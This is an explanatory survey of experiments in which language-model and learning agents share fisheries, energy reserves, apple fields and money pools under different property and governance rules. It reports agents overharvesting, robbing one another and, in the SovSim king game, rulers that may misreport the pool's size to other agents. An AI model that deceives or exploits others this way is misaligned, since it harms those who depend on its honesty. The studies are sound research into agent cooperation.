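# How property rights, enforcement and governance rules change outcomes in simulated agent societies

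## Shared-resource games and what it means to add rules to them

A simulated agent society is a computer program in which several artificial agents act in a shared environment over many rounds, and each agent's actions affect what the others can do next. In most recent examples, the agents are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which read a description of their situation and respond with an action. Researchers use these societies to study cooperation, markets and government on a small scale.

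Many of these experiments use an institution-free sandbox, where agents act and may talk but have no binding rules, ownership or penalties. They often use up whatever they share. Other experiments add an institution, meaning a set of rules that determines who may do what, who sees what, and what happens when an agent breaks a rule. How much difference the institution makes depends on the problem it has to solve. This is usually a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

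### Public goods and common-pool resources

A public good is a benefit that members pay for by contributions and that everyone shares, including those who gave nothing. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a bare version. Each of $n$ players has one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. The program multiplies the contributions by a factor $k$ and divides the result equally, so with $n_c$ contributors a player receives

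$$\frac{k\,n_c}{n} + (1 \text{ if the player kept its unit}).$$

With four players and $k=2$, each contributed unit gives half a unit to every player, including the contributor. A contributor therefore gives up 1 unit and gets back 0.5, so a player does better by keeping its unit whatever the others do. Yet each player ends with 2 units if all four contribute and only 1 if all four keep theirs. A player who keeps its unit and still collects its share is a free rider. The outcome in which everyone keeps their unit is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

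A common-pool resource is a stock that many users can draw on, such as the fish in a lake, and each unit one user takes leaves less for the others. The problem is overuse, whereas with a public good it is that people contribute too little. The stock regrows from what users leave behind, so how much they take now affects how much is available later.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory behind shared-resource games to the economist H. Scott Gordon, who argued in 1954 that fishermen with open access to a fishery compete away the surplus it could have yielded. Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. Elinor Ostrom documented communities that sustained shared resources through monitoring, penalties that rise with repeated offences, and government at several levels. Her cases are the reason to expect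 that rules might also matter in a simulation.

### The GovSim fishery

Many of the later experiments build on the fishing game in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which is part of GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents, all running on the same language model, fish a lake for up to twelve months. Each month, every agent privately chooses how many tons to catch, and the program carries out the five choices at once. It then publishes each agent's catch and lets the agents talk. They can propose a limit, complain or make promises, but nothing they say is binding. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and fishing ends.

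The agents can also ask for more fish than the lake holds. *Kant-Q* (2026), which rebuilds the fishery for a learning algorithm, describes how the program then hands out the fish one ton at a time, each to a random agent whose request is not yet filled, until the lake is empty.

If $S_t$ is the stock at the start of a month and $R_t$ the total catch, then above the collapse point

$$S_{t+1} = \min\big(100,\; 2(S_t - R_t)\big).$$

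The stock holds steady as long as $R_t$ is no more than half of $S_t$. A full lake therefore supports a total catch of 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent. When the lake is less than full, the sustainable catch is smaller.

| Catch per agent | Stock before | Total catch | Left in lake | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 15 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 10, after a month at 15 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
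| 5, after a month at 15 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0, after a month at 15 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

If each agent catches 15 tons in one month, the fish stock falls by half. If the group then returns to its previously sustainable catch of 10 tons each, it empties the lake. The stock can recover fully in one month only if everyone stops fishing for that month.

The dilemma shows up when only one agent overfishes. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. That leaves 40 tons of fish in the lake, which grow to 80. If all five then take only 6 tons each the next month, 50 remain and the lake fills up again. Over the two months, the overfisher lands 26 tons, 6 more than if it had shown restraint. Each of the others lands 16 tons, 4 less than they would have otherwise. The group loses 10 tons overall.

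Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in the fishery and in two other scenarios with the same mathematics, a pasture for sheep and a river that factories pollute. Each model played each scenario five times. The main measure was the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasted all twelve months. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, reached 53.3%, followed by Claude-3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the others scored zero, and several lost the resource in the first month of every run. Those groups averaged 20 tons per agent, an even split of a full lake, when a year of restraint would have brought each agent 120 tons.

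The agents failed partly because they miscalculated. When asked in isolation how much to harvest, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and their scores on that test correlated strongly with survival. Among the four models with a survival rate above 10%, agents that could not communicate overused the resource by 22% compared with agents that could. Adding one sentence that told each agent the stock would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount lengthened survival by about four months on average. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?"

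In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take a moderate catch, but persuasion was their only option because they could not fine it or keep it off the lake.

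### Reproductions and newer models

These results describe models from 2024, and they have held up unevenly. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran only the fishery, with three runs per model. The previously tested models passed or failed as they had before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o both kept the lake alive for the year, but GPT-4-turbo caught the full 120 tons per agent and GPT-4o only about 71, so a model can have a perfect survival rate and still leave much of the available catch unused. The smaller GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but it scored perfectly when given the universalization sentence.

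Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, compared several kinds of prompt and found that most of the gain came from the number in the prompt rather than the moral question. Prompts with explicit figures consistently beat abstract ethical ones. This makes sense because the number gives the agent the safe catch, which weak models had trouble working out for themselves. They also found that model size no longer separates success from failure as it did in 2024. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, sustained the resource.

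Other models from the past year or so still fail. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used the same lake but required each agent to secure 7 tons a month or drop out for good. This should be easy, since the five agents need 35 tons and a full lake yields 50. Without laws, all five agents lasted the year in all five runs with GPT-5.4 Mini, in three with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in none with Claude Haiku 4.5. With Mistral Large 3, the group never overfished and the lake lasted all twelve months in every run, but on average fewer than two of the five agents did.

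Newer models also fail differently. Rehm describes the older models' problem as greedy overharvesting, and notes that in his runs a single agent almost never took more than the whole group's safe catch. Instead, the Haiku agents' combined catch exceeded the safe total in every round they played. Equal agents kept the pool near capacity in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), but that game gives them a share of whatever they leave in it.

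The battery-storage study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is the clearest recent example of failure because it shows where failure begins. Four agents run homes that produce electricity by day and need it at night. Each home needs 10 kilowatt-hours at night but has a daytime surplus of only 7.25, so it is short by 2.75 and the group by 11. Agents can store surplus privately, contribute some to a shared reserve, switch off flexible demand, or draw on the reserve, with the public grid as a costly fallback. The reserve holds 60 kilowatt-hours and regrows fastest when half full. The researchers varied only the speed of regrowth, setting its peak at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours per round while the group's shortfall stayed at 11.

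The agents could not talk or see what the others took. They were instructed to keep their own supply going for as long as the run lasted, and warned that drawing heavily could reduce later capacity for everyone. The three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, each played 24 rounds with copies of themselves.

All three models kept the reserve at or very near its most productive level when regrowth could cover the need, and drew it down when it could not. At the harshest setting, 29 of 30 runs ended with an effectively empty reserve, and the same four homes that had drained it used over 90% of the fallback energy in the second half of the run. The shortfall they had failed to absorb was small, starting at 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round, or less than half a kilowatt-hour per home. More reasoning effort preserved most of the reserve for Gemini but did not help the other two models.

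In the researchers' calculations, a single planner choosing one policy for all four homes under the same physics avoided the loss and kept the reserve healthy. So did four selfish homes, provided they were patient enough to value each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, the selfish homes drained the reserve much as the language models did. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the result. The calculations allow only simple policies with fixed proportions and assume an endless game, whereas the real runs stopped at 24 rounds, so the match between impatient homes and the language models is only suggestive. The experiment also does not show whether the models planned poorly, misread regrowth or failed to coordinate. The cause matters for designing a rule, because a number in the prompt might correct a misreading but do little for agents who understand the reserve and expect the others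 to drain it.

### Four ways a rule can enter

Adding a rule to a simulation can mean removing an action, changing a payoff, changing what the agents see, or only stating the rule in the prompt.

Removing an action is the bluntest way to add a rule. If the program blocks any catch above 10 tons, five agents cannot take more than 50 tons and a full lake stays full. Even the weakest model of 2024 would have scored 100% under this rule, and we would have learned nothing about the model from its score. A property right is an enforceable claim to use a resource and to keep others from using it. Programs often enforce property rights by removing actions, for example by making it impossible to harvest a neighbour's plot. Expelling an agent removes all of its actions.

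A rule that changes payoffs still allows an action but alters what it earns. The usual form is a sanction, a penalty or reward that an agent receives from other agents or the environment for what it does. The overfisher in the earlier example gained 6 tons, so a fine of 4 leaves it 2 tons ahead and a fine of 7 makes overfishing a loss. If the program catches only half of all offences, the fine has to exceed 12 to deter an agent that decides by its average payoff. Contracts also change payoffs. They are agreements to transfer payoff between agents depending on what they do, and the environment carries them out. In Rehm's fishery, where agents may also vote on their own laws, a law can set both a catch limit and the fraction of any excess that the program takes back. Such a law is close to a ban if the program takes all of the excess, but little more than a fee if it takes a small fraction.

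Rules about information are easier to overlook. GovSim publishes each agent's catch. The homes in the battery study see only the state of the reserve, and the players in Willis and colleagues' study see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. Agents cannot single out an overfisher if they cannot see individual catches, so whether penalties can work at all may depend on disclosure. Disclosure may also matter without penalties, if agents behave differently when others can see what they do.

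Finally, a rule can be written or enforced. A written rule appears in the agents' instructions but has no consequence for breaking it, whereas the environment carries out a consequence when an agent breaks an enforced rule. Instructions alone can change results substantially. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with a Qwen3.5 model and no communication between agents. Agents with an ordinary reasoning prompt sustained the fishery for 46.5% of the twelve rounds on average, and the resources in the other two scenarios for much less. When each agent first had to work out whether the resource was contested and how the group ought to divide it, the average over the three scenarios rose from 26.5% to 85.2%, without any penalty.

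The effect of a rule's wording depends on how the model interprets it, so the wording can help or fail for reasons that have little to do with the rule. An enforced fine usually involves wording too, since the fine has to be announced in the prompt. An experiment that compares "no rule" with "announced and enforced fine" therefore changes two things at once, and separating their effects requires another run with the announcement alone.

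### What a baseline without rules can and cannot show

A sandbox without institutions serves as a control group. If the lake, the model and the instructions stay fixed and researchers add one rule, the difference in survival is the effect of that rule. The plentiful conditions in the battery study similarly rule out the explanation that the prompt alone makes agents drain resources. A baseline can also reveal pressures that don't appear in any single run. Willis and colleagues let simulated users copy whichever models and instructions had earned the most, and in larger groups selfish strategies took over and total welfare fell.

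The measured effect of a rule depends on how the agents behave without it, which varies with the model and the wording of the game. GPT-5.4 Mini already keeps all five of Rehm's fishers alive every time, so no law can improve on its score in that lake, while Haiku does poorly enough that almost any law can look good. Curvo and colleagues kept the fishery's underlying mathematics but recast it as a shared house where tenants must clear accumulating rubbish. Nearly all the models that had wrecked the lake then cooperated for the full year. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that a claim should be only as strong as the checks behind it, and that policy advice needs the strictest checks. By that standard, a collapse under a single wording justifies further investigation but does not yet support a claim about commons in general.

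The GovSim sandbox has some property rights and other protections built in. An agent owns the fish it lands, and no one can steal them. The published catches are always accurate. No outsiders arrive except in the newcomer test, however rich the lake becomes. Real fishing communities have to establish all of these conditions themselves, often at considerable expense. The sandbox leaves out the rules that limit the catch itself, such as licences, quotas and closed seasons, and it has no one with the authority to enforce them.

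## Property rights: exclusive territories and land that can be robbed

Nobody owns the lake in GovSim. Economists have long argued that a resource lasts longer when someone owns it, because the owner of a lake also owns next year's fish. Two older experiments let agents acquire something close to ownership. In 2017, agents that learned by trial and error drove one another away from patches of apples. In 2024, LLM agents robbed each other until they had all submitted to one protector. Neither experiment shows how current models behave, because the 2017 agents had no language and the 2024 agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. They are still useful because hardly any later experiments have tested ownership as directly.

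### Why an owner might hold back

In the GovSim fishery, when the lake is well below capacity, a ton of fish left in the water becomes two tons the next month. If five agents then split the stock equally, the agent that left the ton gets back 0.4 tons, which is 0.6 less than it gave up. A sole owner would get back both tons, so it would gain by waiting as long as it values a ton next month at more than half a ton today.

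Demsetz (1967) argues in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* that when everyone may hunt or farm the same land, each user keeps all of what it takes, while other users and later generations bear part of the loss. The users could agree to take less, but they would all have to negotiate and then police the agreement. A single owner can keep others out and so benefits from saving resources for later. Demsetz compares this owner to a broker between present and future users, because the land's value today depends on what it will yield later. Ownership also simplifies bargaining. A farmer who objects to a neighbour's dam can pay the neighbour to stop building, whereas on common land someone else could start building the next day.

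Keeping others out itself takes effort and resources, and Demsetz argued that property rights develop only when the gains outweigh them. His main example is hunting land in eastern Canada. Jesuit records from the 1630s and 1640s give no evidence of private hunting territories among the Montagnais, who lived around Quebec. The fur trade then made furs more valuable and hunting more intense. By the early eighteenth century, hunters were marking their own grounds by carving crests into trees. Families on the Labrador Peninsula retaliated against trespassers, and some hunted a different quarter of their land each year. Similar rights did not develop on the southwestern plains, where no animal was worth as much and herds wandered across any boundary. Demsetz considered these cases consistent with his theory but wrote that a rigorous test would need far more evidence.

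People can also waste a resource without exhausting it. In Gordon's *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), fishermen compete away the surplus. In 2021 the economist Jonathan Karpoff traced the commons problem to rights of use that do not exclude others, and argued that such rights encourage people to put effort into grabbing value instead of creating it. A survival rate does not measure this loss, because a lake can last all year while the agents around it spend their days fighting over it.

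Ostrom (2000), in *Private and Common Property Rights*, treats property as a bundle of separate rights, including the right to exclude others, that individuals or groups can hold. A fisher, for example, may have the right to take fish but not to keep others away or sell the fishing ground.

### A patch of apples and a time-out beam

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues built a game in which agents move around a grid and collect apples. An empty spot can grow a new apple only if other apples remain within two squares, and regrowth is faster when more apples are nearby.

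| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if the neighbours stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Picking a dense patch down to one or two apples cuts its regrowth rate to a tenth, and picking every apple stops regrowth until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring reward. Each agent learned separately and was rewarded only for its own apples. The agents could not talk or make agreements, but they could fire a "time-out beam" that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. The agent that was hit lost harvesting time, and the one that fired lost some time to chasing and aiming, but the beam did not directly change anyone's score. No rule assigned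 apples to anyone, so an agent held a patch only as long as it could drive others off.

Perolat and colleagues measured the results for the whole group, since one agent's score reveals little about the state of the resource. For $N$ agents and $T$ steps, where agent $i$ collects $R^i$ apples and does so at step $t^i$ on average, their measures of efficiency ($U$), equality ($E$) and sustainability ($S$) are the averages over many games of

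$$U=\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T},\qquad E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i},\qquad S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i.$$

Efficiency is the number of apples the group collects per step. Equality is 1 when all agents collect the same amount and about 0.08 when one of twelve agents collects everything. Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect apples. It is about 500 if the harvest is spread evenly over the 1,000 steps, and about 250 if an even harvest stops halfway because the apples have run out. It doesn't measure how many apples agents collect, so it needs to be read together with efficiency. Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out.

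A lone agent learned to harvest almost optimally, because any apple it left was still there when it came back. In a group of twelve, an apple that one agent spares will probably go to another. However, the two tests used different maps. The lone agent played on a small map where even random movement sometimes clears all the apples, while the group played on a larger one designed so that several agents could easily clear it but one could not.

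The group went through three phases as it learned. For about 900 games, the agents wandered and picked apples as they came across them, which kept the apples plentiful and the group's total harvest high. They also stopped using the beam, since it brought them nothing. Then they learned to harvest so well that, at the worst point, they stripped the map about halfway through each game and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 games, they discovered that hitting a rival with the beam left more apples for themselves. Fighting spread, and both efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their starting levels.

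This recovery did not require territory. Agents in time-out cannot harvest, so constant fighting reduced the harvesters to a number the apples could support. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the game ended.

### One agent with a territory

To test ownership more closely, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. It learned to keep the others out of one area, where it generally kept the stock of apples healthy. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others did but collected more apples. The other eleven had most of the map to themselves and generally depleted the apples there. The agent with the beam could count on harvesting the apples it left, though it had no greater concern for the future than the others.

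The researchers gave all twelve agents the beam again and changed the layout of the map. Three of the new maps had the same apples in the same places but different walls. One had regions with a single entrance, one had regions with two extra entrances, and one had no walls. Inequality was higher where the regions were easier to defend. On the single-entrance map, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time, though the others eventually caught up. A fourth map also had single entrances, but the apples in one region stood closer together and regrew faster. On that map, the early leader's advantage was permanent. On the maps with extra entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no lasting advantage.

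All the agents had the same abilities, so the inequality came from the walls and from which agents happened to learn first. The comparison of maps covers equality but not the total harvest, so it does not show whether the group gained anything in exchange.

Two later test suites made defending territory a standard exercise. *Commons Harvest: Closed*, a game in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), has rooms of apples that an agent can defend by firing at anyone who emerges from the corridor. Its designers describe capturing a room as the intended solution, because an agent that controls the entrance has a reason not to overharvest. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a variant in which two agents must defend a room together, so each has to trust the other to guard the door and harvest with restraint. This arrangement is closer to Ostrom's group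 property than to Demsetz's single owner. Some of the partners in the variant learned to respect a boundary partly because a large artificial penalty during training discouraged them from crossing the middle of the room.

### Farming, robbery and submission

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave each of nine LLM agents 10 units of land and 2 units of food. An agent ate 1 unit of food a day and chose one action: farm, rob, trade or donate, though no agent ever donated. Farming yielded food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1.

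Farming on the starting land yields 5 units of food on average, enough for five days, and nine harvests in ten cover at least the day's meal. Hunger alone therefore cannot explain why the agents robbed each other, even though the researchers describe this world as one of scarcity.

An agent facing a robber can resist or concede. If it resists, the robber's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{robber wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_r-s_t)}},$$

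where $s_r$ and $s_t$ are the strengths of the robber and the target. Strengths vary around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so even a robber 0.4 stronger than its target wins only about 60% of the time. Luck has a large part in who comes out on top.

An agent that concedes becomes the robber's permanent subordinate. Its superior may take any amount of its land or food, and in return is supposed to protect it from others. If the superior later concedes to a third agent, its subordinates go with it. Nobody can leave a group, so groups can merge but not split, and as long as agents keep conceding, they will all end up under a single ruler.

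Dai and colleagues compare this with the social contract of Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people would escape a war of all against all by handing authority to a sovereign. All four runs with the standard settings ended with one agent ruling the rest, which happened on day 21 in the run that the researchers chart in detail. Across 85 runs, including those with altered settings, the mix of actions changed sharply once there was a single ruler.

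| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the target resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Offers accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The agents offered more trades under a ruler but were no more willing to accept them. By these averages, they accepted about a third of offers before they had a ruler and 30% after.

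### How much the instructions decided

The agents' instructions account for some of the fall in robbery. After conceding, an agent reads that it must accept everything its superior does, may not act against its superior, and may target only members of its own group. Another line in the prompt template restricts robbery to agents who are not subordinates. Once all nine agents belong to one group, the eight subordinates have almost nobody left to rob. Resistance also falls because the simulation does not let subordinates refuse a superior's robbery. Separating the effect of these restrictions from any change in how the agents choose would require a run that imposed the same limits from the first day without a ruler.

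The instructions also encouraged the earlier violence. The prompt told agents "You're not restrained by any ethical considerations" and said that robbery could raise their social position while farming could not. It instructed agents with less than 1 unit of food to rob next, and advised agents who were robbed to keep resisting until they had lost to the same agent many times. The prompt therefore largely predetermined the shift from fighting to submission.

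The outcome was sensitive to top-p, a setting that limits how far a model may stray from its most probable answers. The standard setting of 1 allows every answer. At 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted, so peace depended on letting the model give some of its less probable answers, although Dai and colleagues suggest that the more predictable agents might have submitted in a longer run. At the high end, the researchers also saw nonsense, including attempts to "party" and "inherit", which were not available actions.

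Memory also affected how quickly a single ruler emerged. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. When they remembered only one, a ruler took more than 90 days to emerge on average, if one emerged at all, because agents that forget their defeats have less reason to give up. Erasing an agent's memory whenever it changed rank increased the time from 21 to 36 days. The number of agents and their numerical scores for aggressiveness and greed made little difference. Dai and colleagues describe the result as a Hobbesian pattern that their prompts and constraints can produce, and caution against treating it as direct evidence about human societies.

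### Who gains, who is shut out and who pays

The apple game supports the economic argument fairly well. The agent that could exclude others preserved its stock, while agents with the same interests and no way to exclude each other depleted theirs. *Artificial Leviathan* does not test this argument because its land never wears out, so overusing a plot does not reduce the owner's later harvests. Security could still improve, since a farmer has more reason to farm if nobody will steal the harvest. The published measures count actions and do not compare how much food or land the agents held, so they cannot show whether the subordinates ended up better off.

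Subordinates in that world have weak property rights, because their land is supposed to be safe from outsiders but not from the ruler. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* later studied this problem by letting one agent take everything left in a shared pool. The earlier simulation enforces obedience, but protection is only a written expectation, and the superior has no separate action for protecting or punishing anyone. Once everyone has submitted, the promise of protection no longer applies because there are no outsiders left.

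Economists have disagreed about how privatizing a commons affects the people who lose access to it. *3.3 The distributive impact of privatization*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explains a 1974 argument by Martin Weitzman that former users lose unless someone compensates them. Suppose that $L$ workers on a commons catch $12-L$ fish each, and that attracting $L$ workers takes a return of $L$ fish each. Under open access, six workers come and each takes home 6 fish. A private owner in a competitive labour market would hire only four, because a fifth would add 3 fish to the catch but cost 5 in wages. The four workers earn 4 fish each, and the owner keeps 16 of the 32 they catch. Total welfare rises because the two who leave have time that is worth more elsewhere than what they added to the catch, but the original users are worse off.

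Compensating the former users or making them the owners could change this. De Meza and Gould (1987), in *Free Access versus Private Property in a Resource*, also found several cases in which everyone who loses free access ends up better off without compensation. The apple game has none of these possibilities, and the agent with the territory cannot hire the other eleven, pay them to stay away or sell its patch. The others have to live off what remains of the commons.

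Exclusion also burdens owners, because keeping control of goods imposes costs on them, as Demsetz (1964) pointed out in *The Exchange and Enforcement of Property Rights*. In the apple game, the burden is time spent on the beam. Perolat and colleagues estimated what agents would earn with different numbers of beam users. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to use it. Each agent gained from being able to defend itself, but average earnings were highest when seven agents did not use the beam.

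A program that simply blocks trespassers would avoid this expense, but it would also make property look cheaper than it is outside a simulation.

### Assigned rights for language-model agents

Almost no experiments from 2025 or 2026 appear to give LLM agents plots, quotas or tradable rights and compare the results with open access. This is surprising because some real fisheries divide their total catch into individual shares. GovSim gives all its agents the same right to fish, and many later studies keep that rule and vary something else.

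A direct test would give each of the five agents a private pond of 20 tons, with the same rate of growth, instead of a share in one lake of 100 tons. Each agent could then safely catch 10 tons every month whatever the others did, so the others could not be the cause if it emptied its pond. Some models probably would have emptied their ponds in 2024, since those that Piatti and colleagues tested often misjudged the safe catch even in isolation. Ownership gives an agent a reason to conserve, but the agent still has to be patient and work out how much it can safely take. The calculations that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made for selfish homes suggest that impatience can cause some of the damage usually blamed on missing property rights.

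A few recent simulations come close to the question. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025), an agent's position on a river determines its access to irrigation water, while fishing depends on how much water reaches the lake. Only the version that taxed farmers for the harm they caused others sustained both farming and fishing. In another version, farming collapsed because a central authority mispredicted the yearly flow of water. An authority that hands out quotas would face the same difficulty, since it would have to base them on a forecast.

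Agents sometimes claim territory even when no rule assigns it. In *TerraLingua* (2026), LLM agents could take energy from each other. Territorial conflict, punishment and displays of dominance were most common when resources were abundant, and some agents defended an area and repeatedly targeted others that entered it. *TerraLingua* attributes this to lower survival pressure, which left agents free to defend territory instead of cooperating. The agents in the apple game first fought over scarce apples and only later fought when apples were plentiful. Neither case neatly fits Demsetz's theory that people defend a resource once it becomes valuable enough to justify the effort.

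Two other platforms include parts of a property system, but neither isolates the effect of ownership. *Emergence World* (2026) gives its LLM agents a tool for stealing computing credits and a written constitution that they can revise. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) includes a game of harvesting from allotments, played by learning agents that do not use language models. Agents designed around a principle of fairness developed habits of helping one another that applied to more situations than the habits of ordinary learners did. Such habits might soften the effects of unequal plots.

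### What models think people own

The effects of ownership rules may also depend on a model's existing assumptions about ownership. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presented 42 disputes to 108 people in China and 24 model configurations. For each dispute, respondents divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the object belonged to each. The instructions told them to judge by the facts, not legal precedent.

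A model's answers were about as similar to a person's as two people's answers were to each other. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, the average similarity was 0.698 between a person and a model, 0.700 between two people and 0.829 between two models. The models also split ownership more evenly than people did. In a dispute over a shared tent, one group of people divided it about equally between the purchaser and the purchaser's partner, and another gave it all to the purchaser. The models gave the purchaser about 70 points, a compromise that neither group had favoured.

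Some differences between people and models would matter in a simulated commons, where agents might have to decide whether someone who loses control of an object still has a claim to it. In one case, a person uncovers a piece of amber, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and a second person later finds and takes it. People mostly agreed that it belonged entirely to the second person, while one group of models gave that person about 40 points and the other gave about 70. When others acknowledged a later holder as the owner, models raised that holder's share by 16 points on average, while people lowered it by about 4. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so recognition may not be the whole cause. If it is, announcing who owns each plot could influence LLM agents more than it would influence people.

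Xiao and colleagues asked the models directly about ownership, so their results do not show whether a model would identify an ownership claim without being asked. The study also did not test whether the models act on these judgments. A model that correctly names the owner of an apple might still take it if its instructions reward collecting apples.

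## Unequal rights over a shared resource: bosses and kings

A rule can also make a shared resource collapse more often. In the apple game, the agent that could drive others away looked after its patch. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Abhilekh Borah tested a different privilege, the right to take any amount from a pool that others still use. Ten of the eleven models sustained the pool in every run when all agents had equal rights, but only two did under a king with this privilege.

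### Four games with one payoff rule

Borah calls the simulation SovSim, short for Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation. Four agents, normally all running on the same model, share a pool worth 120 dollars for up to twelve months. As in GovSim, whatever they leave doubles, up to the starting amount. The pool collapses if they leave less than 12. The agents cannot talk to each other, and they play one of four games:

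- **Equals.** Four citizens choose at the same time, and each may take up to 30.
- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what each of them took and then chooses, with the same limit of 30.
- **King.** Three peasants choose first, each with a limit of 30. The king sees their choices and may then take everything that is left.
- **King who may misreport.** The king first announces how much the pool holds, truthfully or not. The peasants see only the announcement.

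A boss may take no more than a worker, so its only advantage is that it moves last and knows what the others did. The king has that advantage too, and may also take any amount of the resource.

If agent $i$ takes $z_i$ and the pool holds $R$ after everyone has taken, the agent earns

$$\pi_i = \frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{R}{4}.$$

A dollar is worth 33 cents to the agent that takes it, or 25 cents to each of the four agents if it stays in the pool. Taking a dollar therefore earns the taker about 8 cents and costs the group as a whole 67 cents.

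Suppose three peasants take 15 each from a full pool, which leaves 75.

| King takes | King earns | Each peasant earns | Pool next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| 0 | 18.75 | 23.75 | 120 |

A king who takes everything earns 5 more that month than a king who takes 15, but he can do it only once. If the peasants keep taking 15 each, a king who also takes 15 for eleven months and empties the pool in the twelfth earns 245 over the year, almost ten times as much as one who empties it in the first month.

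### How often the pool survived

Borah ran each game five times with each model. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve months.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
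| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

For the first six models, which Borah studied in most detail, the survival rate fell by an average of 53.3% under a boss, 76.7% under a king and 86.7% under a king who could misreport, compared with the game among equals. Across all eleven models, the falls were 34.5%, 72.7% and 87.3%. The average fall under a boss was smaller in the larger sample because four of the five added models sustained the pool under a boss. Newer models did not reliably do better, since GPT-4o's kings sustained the pool in every run and GPT-5's never did.

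A shared pool can survive even when agents take very unequal amounts from it. GPT-5's boss took about 30 every month, while each of its three workers took about 9. The pool survived because the workers took little enough to keep the total at about 57, just under the 60 that a full pool can replace.

The limit on the boss made a large difference. Across the first six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 months under a boss and 4.5 under a king. The program prevents the boss from taking more than 30. Borah likens this limit to Ostrom's graduated penalties, but SovSim doesn't penalize anyone.

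Borah also measured what share of the remaining pool the boss or king took each month. Models whose rulers took a larger share had shorter-lived pools, with a correlation of −0.93 across the first six models and −0.86 across all eleven. Some of this correlation is built into the game, which ends when a ruler takes everything. The −0.93 figure also averages each model's results over the three unequal games. In the basic king game alone, the same six models' published averages give a weaker correlation of about −0.69. One reason is that Llama-3.3-70B's king took 60 of the remaining 75 in the first month and nothing in the second, so its average share was only 40% even though it had caused most of the pool's depletion.

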